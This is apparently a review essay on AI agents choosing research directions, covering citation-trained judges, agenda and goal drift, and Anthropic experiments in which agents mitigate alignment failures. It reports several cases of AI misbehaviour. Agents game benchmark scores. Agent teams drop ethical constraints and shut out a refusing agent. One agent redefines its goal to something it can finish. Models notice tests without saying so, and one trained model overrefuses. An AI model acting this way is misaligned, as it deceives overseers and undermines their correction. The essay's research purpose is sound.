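These results probably overstate ClaimNov's performance somewhat. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the ideas and disguises and also served as the final judge, and another language model decided which ideas researchers had later published. The checks also worked from fixed lists of papers, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would find the right paper in the whole literature. Still, the checks differed so much that "the system verified that the idea is new" is hard to interpret without knowing which check the system used.

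### Training a judge on citations

Developers could train models to judge ideas better if they had enough examples of good and bad choices. Ten researchers cannot supply many, but scientific papers come with citations, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat as the research community's verdict. They define a paper's potential impact as

I(p) = Σ E[cₜ(p)]

where E[cₜ(p)] is the expected number of new citations in year t after publication, and the sum runs over all future years. A judge has good taste, in this sense, if it can tell which of two papers has the greater impact.

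To train such a judge, Tong and colleagues assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had received far more citations than the other. The model read each paper's title and abstract, reasoned about them, and was rewarded for picking the more cited paper. Training raised one 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test set from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, with accuracy rising from 71.7% to 83.1%.

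Some of the gain may come from models answering more consistently. The scoring took account of whether a model chose the same paper when the order was reversed, and one small model scored only 5.3% before training, far below what random guessing between two papers would suggest. But the 30-billion-parameter model had a reasonable score before training and still improved considerably, so it probably learned something about which papers attract citations.

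Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Given a paper, the second model writes several follow-up ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Evaluators preferred the trained model's ideas to those it wrote before training. This is weaker evidence than the citation tests because the ideas had no citations to count, and because training a model on one judge's preferences may mostly teach it to write ideas that judges prefer.

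One of the judge's correct answers shows how it has learned to predict citations. It was given two papers published a week apart, one on an optimization algorithm for training language models and the other on generating varied training examples. After comparing their topics, practical relevance and "citation momentum", it chose the algorithm because optimization methods stay relevant for longer. This approach is sensible for predicting citations, but it doesn't require judging whether either paper was correct or whether some other problem deserved the work more.

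Citations also reflect many things besides a good choice of problem. Researchers cite datasets and surveys because they use them, so Liu and colleagues excluded such papers when choosing sources for their generated ideas. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, add that visibility and the dynamics of a research community affect both citations and awards. They gave models information from before a cutoff date and asked them to predict what happened to papers afterward. Predicting awards was among the hardest tasks, and the best tool-using agent in one comparison put only 33.6% of new papers in the correct tier out of four. Ye and colleagues attribute this difficulty to noise and subjectivity in peer review. If they are right, a model would have to predict reviewers' tastes as well as research quality to score well on awards.

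A judge trained on past approval would therefore learn which problems researchers have tended to reward, and would do best while their priorities stayed the same. It would have no examples of problems that nobody studied, because those problems produced no papers to cite. Comparing papers only within a field would also not teach it to detect when the whole field was neglecting something. Tong and colleagues define impact over an unlimited future, but papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, so success on them mostly means predicting early attention.

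In alignment research, such a judge might favor a convenient new test that many laboratories will use over a study showing that a popular test is misleading. The study could be more valuable, particularly if it prevents a company from releasing a dangerous model, but the citation count would not reflect the company's decision. Training on safety researchers' preferences would avoid this mismatch, and Baig and colleagues intend their benchmark as a test for methods that improve models' research judgment. But their labels come from ten people at two organizations, so a model that learned to match them perfectly would also overlook whatever those people overlook.

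## How a research agenda drifts toward what can be scored

A judge with a slight preference for measurable problems does little harm when it chooses one project, but that preference can shape most of the research agenda if the judge chooses every project for a year. Agenda drift occurs when what a group or system studies gradually moves away from what the people responsible would endorse, without anyone deciding that it should. It can happen without an obviously bad decision, because each step can look sensible given the latest results.

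A research agenda may drift because an agent prefers problems with clear scores or puts more effort into whatever succeeded early. During a long run, the agent may lose track of the original purpose. Agents may also inherit earlier agents' choices of problem by learning from their papers.

### Choosing by recorded progress

Suppose an agent must choose between two problems. Progress on the first is worth 3 units and registers on an existing test 90% of the time. Progress on the second is worth 10 units but registers only 20% of the time, because nobody has a good test for it. An agent that maximizes the progress it expects to record will choose the first problem, even though it is less valuable, because 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 is greater than 10 × 0.2 = 2.0.

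This choice is a mistake if people can still benefit from progress that the test misses, because the agent has then given up 7 of the 10 units available. It is correct if nobody can use a result they cannot confirm. A slightly better test would change the choice, since the second problem would be worth 3.0 if its progress registered 30% of the time. But an agent that chooses by recorded progress has little reason to build such a test unless it gets credit for doing so.

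Good tests are often missing where research is hardest. *Argus* (2026), which describes a system for long-running agents, observes that self-improving agents work today where feedback is plentiful. But in chip design and materials research, researchers are often still trying to develop the measurement that would settle a question. Hao and colleagues found that human scientists who use AI also favor subjects with plentiful data.

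### Effort that follows early success

A second illustration shows how a small difference can grow. Two lines of research start with equal effort. After each round, an agent multiplies the effort on each line by its measured success, which is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, and then rescales the total to what it was before. After n rounds, the first line's share of the effort is

0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ)

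The first line of research gets 60% of the effort after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. The second line succeeds two thirds as often as the first but ends up with less than 2%. If the agent had divided effort in proportion to the success rates each round, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40.

Concentrating effort this way is reasonable if measured success is a good guide to value. But the second line of research may have scored lower only because its problem is harder or its test is worse. Once that line receives almost no effort, it produces few results that could correct the mistake.

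*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* compares two ways of using experimental results to guide an AI system's ideas. In both, a language model proposed ideas, software turned them into code, and the system learned from the experiments' scores. The two tasks were to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible and to improve a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems.

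In the search version, the model saw earlier ideas and their scores. After the first round, it wrote both new ideas and variants of ideas that had beaten the starting method. The researchers split these evenly at first, then gradually increased the share of variants. The table compares the best results with those of people who had worked on the same tasks.

| Task | Starting method | Best result from search | Best human result |
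|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time to reach the standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* also reports that search did significantly better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback. But only one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, kept improving with more rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a simplified training method for the mathematics task, used it in every later round, and soon reached its best score by adjusting settings.

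In the other version, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of what earns a high reward. They rewarded Qwen3-30B according to how well its ideas scored, and any idea that failed to run scored zero. Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from about 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. On the speed task, 51 of 128 proposals at the start used one of two simple ideas: swapping one standard component for another, or averaging saved versions of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 did. The model also reasoned less before each proposal, probably because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas that often failed to run.

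A laboratory that tracked only the average would have seen steady improvement here. But one excellent idea is often more useful to researchers than a hundred adequate ones, and the training did little to push the model toward excellent ideas. The researchers tried penalizing similar ideas but stopped after seeing no clear early gains.

Both versions used experimental scores, so relying on scores does not always cause such a severe collapse. It also matters whether the system keeps asking for new ideas. People set the problem in both tasks, so the study is evidence about how approaches narrow. An agent with the same incentives would probably also narrow its range of problems if it could choose them, but the experiment did not test this.

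Early choices can also have lasting effects without further training. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that independent agents working on the same task leveled off at substantially different scores, and that considerable extra computing did not close the gaps. Some agents seemed to spend much of their time refining weaker solutions while others had found better ones.

### Losing sight of the purpose

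Over a long run, an agent may also depart from the goal people gave it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the hardest tests, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in the fund, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end. Once the fund reached a set size, the agent had to notice, return to the original goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

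The agents drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. The agents were worse at selling old stocks than at buying suitable new ones. A research agent with this weakness might start the right new projects but keep running old ones that no longer served their purpose.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, which led to much less drift in most cases. When they instead replaced the agents' own past responses with nonsense, drift increased as the examples accumulated. This suggests the agents were copying patterns in their earlier behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

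Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a similar simulation and found that every model they tested except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 quarters. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across their tests. Some of the others recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

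Inherited drift could be a problem when one agent takes over a research project from another, because the new agent learns what the project is about partly from its predecessor's work. It is uncertain how serious this would be. When Menon and colleagues repeated their test in a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect depended heavily on the setting, and neither that simulation nor the original one involved choosing research problems.

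A model's existing preferences may also influence where it drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to abandon either value. Violations tended to increase as a session went on. The experiments covered only three pairs of values, but a model's preferences among research directions might affect a long project similarly.

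*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that the software that compresses an agent's record during a long project can also cause goal drift by silently erasing material. An agent can lose its objective in a single study too. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a case in which The AI Scientist set out to reduce the computing cost of training without losing accuracy, but its work directly conflicted with that aim.

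Teams of agents can lose sight of a task's purpose when they divide up the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compared teams with single agents running the same model. Each of the 12 tasks set a business goal against an ethical concern. One asked for a plan to increase a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending.

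Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behavior less closely. In the consulting tasks, the teams scored 2.9 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.3 points lower when the researchers excluded refusals. In the transcripts, agents working on narrow parts of a task ignored constraints on the whole task. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it.

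Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases like these exist, and they did not study research agendas. Still, a team of research agents would probably divide its work similarly. If one agent has to raise a test score and another write up the results, there may be no agent responsible for checking whether the score still measures what the project was meant to study.

### Agents that read earlier agents' work

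Drift can continue after a project ends if later agents read its papers, since what a model reads affects what it proposes. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that a model's answers collapse when the model retrieves documents it wrote.

Human authors can also spread a model's answers. Someone writing about the best movie of all time might ask ChatGPT for a list of movies, then write every word of the article themselves. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, but a model that later retrieved it would be reading an earlier model's answer. *RAG Collapse* notes that people cause a similar effect when they all rely on the same sources, though AI makes it much cheaper to produce many derivative articles.

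AI agents could pass on a preference for easily scored problems through the papers they publish. If agents mostly study these problems, later agents will find more papers, datasets and established comparisons for them, so new work on them will be easier to do and to justify. Other problems will seem harder, partly because earlier agents neglected them.

The literature's bias toward positive results could also grow. This bias may be why models propose so few null hypotheses. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), as summarized in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), argues that AI systems amplify the bias in the hypotheses they generate. If agents also publish mainly positive results, the next generation of models will learn from an even more distorted record.

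Automated peer review could reinforce the problem. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) argues that AI systems that write papers and those that review them can adapt to each other until papers that suit the reviewers crowd out more exploratory work. It cites a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that agents had written about experiments they never ran. An AI reviewer might also reject a promising but uncertain proposal because it looks less finished.

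The evidence for several parts of this process comes mainly from simulations and experiments designed to fool reviewers. It does not show how far AI-written papers have already changed which problems scientists study.

### The longest runs so far

Very little direct evidence exists on how AI-run research agendas develop over months. The closest is a single run of about ten weeks, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026). One agent had the job of improving an unusual neural network for recognizing images. It proposed about a hundred changes, tested them one at a time and kept a log. Changes that improved accuracy stayed in the network, and the agent undid the rest.

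The first change the agent kept accounted for about 80% of the total gain on the first benchmark. Progress later slowed so much that only 6 of 29 consecutive proposals helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent went on proposing similar changes to the network's settings until the researchers gave it access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code. The share of proposals that changed code then rose from 5% to 76%. Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they could not tell which one caused the increase.

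The agent's instructions listed possible research directions, but it never pursued several of them on its own initiative. One was to repeat experiments with different random starting points, which would have helped show whether the small gains were real. This cannot directly raise accuracy, so the project's rules did not reward it. The agent also ignored some ideas that could have raised its score, such as learning from a larger network, so the rules do not explain every omission.

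Safdar and Saadeldin call this pattern success-chasing because the agent preferred ideas close to its latest success. It also retreated to cautious proposals after a bold idea failed, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the final phase, it found a small improvement and then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote notes such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation.

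Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this behavior to their own workflow. An agent that has to build on its best result and undo everything else will tend to make small, safe changes, whatever its preferences. They did not compare workflows or repeat the run, so this explanation is tentative. If it is correct, an agent can follow its instructions and still drift, and replacing it with a more capable model may not solve the problem.

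Agents have drifted in a different way in shorter runs on more open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version, and both reviews were clear rejections.

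One agent studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because of early positive results. The other agent had to find a way to detect when a model that works on tables encounters data unlike its training data. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

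The second agent moved toward a paper it could complete rather than toward a high score, since it ended with a negative result. *Argus* warns that an objective can degrade in this way, "toward whatever the executor happens to be able to finish". The experiment's design may have contributed, because it required a paper and did not let the agent give up. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw many of the same failures.

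People supplied the research question in all of these runs. No published study appears to have followed agents that chose their own questions for months, so the case for agenda drift over that long rests on shorter runs, simulations and reasoning about incentives. It is also unclear whether agents drift more than people, who can become attached to an approach that once worked too. Safdar and Saadeldin did not have a human researcher work on the same problem for comparison.

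### When leaving the plan is justified

Researchers often make discoveries by leaving their original plan, and Alon treats these changes of plan as a normal part of research. Anthropic's agents found their enzyme system by following up something odd. A supervisor who prevented every change of direction would also prevent discoveries like these.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish justified changes in a research question from drift. For example, an agent might start by studying the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, through a series of individually reasonable steps, end up working on benchmarks for prompts. To catch this, a monitoring system would record the original question and the evidence for and against each hypothesis. It would flag any new question that was too different from the original and then examine why the agent had changed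 course. The change would be justified if the evidence showed that the original question was badly posed, but would count as drift if the new question merely suited what the agent was already doing.

Measuring similarity is a crude test. It could flag an excellent new question and miss an agent that stays on topic while avoiding the hardest part of the problem. Examining the reasons is more informative but harder. For example, the agent that failed to build a detector could have cited six failed approaches as evidence that its question was badly posed. Someone would have had to recognize that small tests, mostly on artificial data, were too weak to support that conclusion.

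It also helps to ask whether the new problem would still look better if both problems were equally easy to score. An unexplained pattern in genetic sequences could pass, because it can be interesting without a benchmark. A switch from studying a model's hidden behavior to raising its refusal score would probably fail. If an agent explains a proposed change and the people responsible knowingly approve it, the change is not agenda drift, even if it turns out badly, because they decided on it.

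### Does automation favor capability research?

If agents make the most progress on problems with clear scores, automation may speed up some fields more than others. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will favor AI capabilities research over alignment research. Capability researchers have many tests with known answers. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. The properties that matter for alignment, such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, are harder to define and score.

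A model may also behave well on an alignment test because it recognizes the test. Lermen cites internal measurements of Claude Mythos Preview indicating that it was aware of being tested in about 29% of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1%. Alignment researchers also face conceptual questions, such as how a system should behave when the people in charge give it conflicting instructions.

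The two fields also often need different kinds of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that capability researchers demonstrate what a system can do, while alignment researchers must demonstrate what nobody can make it do. One success can be enough to show a capability, but thousands of good responses do not rule out a dangerous exception. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that some alignment tasks are unsafe to verify. For example, the most direct way to learn whether a model would misuse control of a company's computers is to give it that control.

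Lermen's argument is strong, but it overstates the reliability of capability scores by claiming that models cannot fake high performance. While researchers were developing the system for *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, AI-generated changes several times gave the network access to the text it was meant to predict, and the researchers had to redesign the evaluation. Capability results can also fail to carry over to new conditions. In the ten-week run, a technique that blends training images reduced accuracy on the first benchmark but improved it on the second, which had more categories and used a larger network.

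Some alignment research also has usable scores. Lermen acknowledges that there are benchmarks for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits could measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much alignment work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. It considers this work harder to evaluate than raising a single score but easier than conceptual research.

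Agents also struggle with capability research when success is hard to define. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two questions, one about controlling personas, which is fairly close to alignment, and a technical one about models for tabular data, and the agents failed at both. Two questions are too few to compare the fields, but the result suggests that whether a problem has a clear test matters more than its field. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction within software engineering. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on tasks that take people years or decades, provided the work was easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas.

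Capability research probably contains more problems of this kind, so it is likely to benefit more from automation. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the danger also depends on whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI systems reach it. Alignment research could meet that deadline despite progressing more slowly than capability research, and could miss it even after speeding up greatly.

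The same preference for clear scores can affect the agenda within alignment research. A company that noticed the imbalance might assign thousands of agents to alignment and see rapid progress, but mostly on failures that already had benchmarks. The researchers who worked on ten such failures caution that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgment errs systematically. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that alignment cannot be measured directly in sufficiently advanced AI, so researchers have to use proxies. Even a good score in a small experiment may not carry over to a real system. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents' most effective method produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a production model.

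## Experiments in which AI agents chose directions in alignment research

Anthropic has run two experiments to test how well AI agents choose an approach to alignment research problems that have a clear score. In April 2026, it reported that agents had far outperformed its own researchers on one problem. In August, it reported that agents had reduced ten alignment failures, and that runs in which the agents chose their own direction did about as well as runs that started from a researcher's idea.

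That comparison is the most direct test so far in this field of directions chosen by humans against directions chosen by AI. But people had already chosen the failures and the tests, so a "direction" in the study meant a training method.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for one people may face later, that of supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels training examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. Ideally the student outperforms its teacher, because it already has abilities that the labels only need to bring out.

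In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the teacher's performance, C is the student's performance after training on correct labels, and S is the student's performance after training with the method under test. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student trained on correct labels 80%, and the student trained with the new method 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student trained with the new method did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as the student trained on correct labels.

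Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could read one another's findings and reuse code. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents in some ways. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for many more hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data helped guide their search. The score of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well their method would do on fresh data. But the difference is very large, and at $22 per agent-hour a laboratory could afford many searches like this.

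Some agents succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One approach reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste if they can try enough different ideas, and Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of it.

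This is plausible when each experiment takes a few hours and ends with a score, but there is no such score for choosing between problems.

### The effect of different starting points

Each of the nine agents had received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example was given. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned starting points, which soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. These agents improved more slowly than the first nine and finished with a lower score, although it was still almost three times the human baseline.

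To measure how widely the agents explored, the researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and tracked the entropy of the distribution over time. Entropy collapsed quickly in the group without starting points but not in the group with them. The starting points contained little advice about what would work, so they seem to have helped mainly by keeping the agents working on different ideas.

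Agents did worse when given more detailed direction. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out. Many of these ideas were similar, and many that sounded well founded did not work. Agents also did worse when required to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they tended to run a small experiment before committing to an idea. These observations come from development runs, and even the main comparison involved only one team of nine in each condition.

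### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The agents had developed their methods on chat responses, so the researchers tried the two most promising ones on mathematics and coding tasks. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. That method depended on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

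In the production test, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so they did not test the 0.97 method at this scale.

The method the researchers tested corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting the preferences and suspect a better one might have helped. They also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the specific data and models used to develop them.

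### Ten failures with existing tests

The August experiment covered more problems and tested generalization more thoroughly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, each in a small open model (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, later retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

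| Failure | Behavior | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards | 67% |
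| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
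| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training the model and sharing their results. They could train the model with each method for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not train the model on their own answers or on those of any stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

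The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks. If b is the untrained model's score on a benchmark and s is the trained model's, the share of the gap closed is

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

and the method's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares:

G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If the method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero. Scoring by the geometric mean therefore discourages agents from concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

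For all ten failures, the best methods also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model on nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents in both Anthropic experiments sometimes tried to game the score, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

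All ten winning methods lowered the model's scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so this check could miss a loss of around ten points, although it ruled out a collapse in ability.

### The human baseline

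Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but they had to come up with the idea themselves. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

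The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals.

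The agents could also learn from their results, while the human researchers had to submit a complete method without seeing how it performed. This was a serious disadvantage because a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks for side effects. If the researchers had seen these results, they could often have adjusted their methods and tried again.

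Each of the agents' winning methods was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score somewhat. The paper acknowledges these points and does not treat the result as a direct comparison. It suggests that agents search for promising methods and people refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

### Thirty human directions and thirty AI ones

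Letting agents develop the human ideas is a fairer test of human direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 new runs, each from one of the 30 human proposals. They told the agents to implement the proposal faithfully, then improve it. The agents could add other techniques, or abandon the proposal if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial.

The researchers compared these runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets matched in the failures and models they covered. Each had seven runs on jailbreaks, six on deception, five on reward hacking, four on sycophancy, four on social bias, three on prompt injection and one on power seeking. Both sets used the same benchmarks and rules, and the same kind of literature survey.

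The best scores rose at a similar rate in both groups and reached similar levels. The researchers conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people to find good methods for problems like these. If so, a laboratory with a measurable failure to fix could free its researchers' time for other work.

One possible reason the human ideas made so little difference is that people and agents often had much the same idea. For deception, the best human proposal and the best AI method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally, using its own honest answers as examples. The human proposal concentrated the training on prompts where the model gave in, while the agents paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts so that the model would learn to correct only the false ones. An agent that was likely to find the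 same basic approach anyway would have saved little work by starting from the human proposal.

Agents may also lose whatever variety the human ideas provide. In a follow-up on jailbreaks, the researchers ran three kinds of team seven times each. One kind had no human idea, one had a single idea that all five agents shared, and one had a different idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. Teams with five different ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. This extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits.

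The experiment therefore mainly tested the effect of a search's starting point. It did not test what would happen if a person kept directing the work as results came in, as research supervisors usually do. An experienced researcher who saw five agents converging on one method might have told two of them to try something else.

The agents that chose their own direction also had plenty of human guidance, because the literature survey gave them detailed instructions for methods that people had invented. The authors point out that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help, because both groups read this literature. In a separate sycophancy test without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without one closed 20.7%. There was only one run of each kind, and repeated runs can differ by more than these two did, but the result suggests that agents benefit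 from earlier human work.

Thirty runs of each kind could also miss a modest difference, especially since they covered seven failures. An average over 30 proposals would not show whether one exceptional idea could help a great deal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the researchers who wrote the proposals, though experienced, may not have been the strongest in the field, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have more time and incentive to develop better ideas.

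In the April experiment, agents spread over several vague directions did considerably better than agents given none, and they stayed spread out. In August, the agents received complete proposals and still converged. The two experiments also used different models and problems, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Together, the results suggest that people can help by keeping a team of agents from all doing the same thing, but that a single detailed suggestion at the start adds little.

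### What the agents chose

When the agents chose their own research directions, they mostly followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. For seven of the ten alignment failures, one broad training method accounted for at least 88% of proposals.

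The agents did sometimes change direction, evidently in response to scores. When working on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched to preference optimization about halfway through, after it had started to produce better results.

The limits that people set also affected these choices. Only two of the 1,601 methods in the study relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which the researchers attribute to the limit of 30 minutes on one processor. That limit was meant to keep the experiments cheap, but it largely excluded a family of methods that laboratories use widely.

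Converging on a few methods did not obviously hurt the agents' scores. Teams typically reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and how broadly they explored did not correlate with how well they did. But benchmark scores cannot show whether agents overlooked a method that would have worked better outside the benchmarks.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether more unusual methods would help by repeating the work on sycophancy and power seeking with a novelty requirement. Another model searched earlier papers, rated how surprising each proposal was on a scale of 1 to 100, and approved only those above 60. The winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41, respectively, for the human ideas.

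The effect on performance was mixed. For power seeking, the unusual method matched the earlier benchmark score and behaved much better in the Petri audit. For sycophancy, it closed 34% of the gap, up from 23%, but did worse in the audit and was barely better than no training. Each failure had only one such run, so either result could be due to chance. Even so, a laboratory that chose between the two sycophancy methods by benchmark score would have picked the one that performed worse in realistic conversations.

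### What people had already decided

The agents chose methods, but people chose the failures, the models, the benchmarks and the limits on acceptable side effects. They selected failures that other researchers had studied widely, and benchmarks that left room for improvement, had at least 25 usable test items and ran in about half an hour. These requirements are sensible for an experiment, but they restricted the agenda to easily measured problems before any agent started work.

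The agents found methods that generalized only when people gave them several different tests to improve at once. When the researchers scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and did worse than no training on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark, likewise made almost no progress on average on tests they had not seen.

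People also had to anticipate undesirable ways of improving the score. In a longer experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had twelve agents spend a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of safety at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check reached 22. The researchers had expected agents to find this shortcut and had added a rule against it. Without it, the agents would have had a strong incentive to put much of their effort into making the model refuse more.

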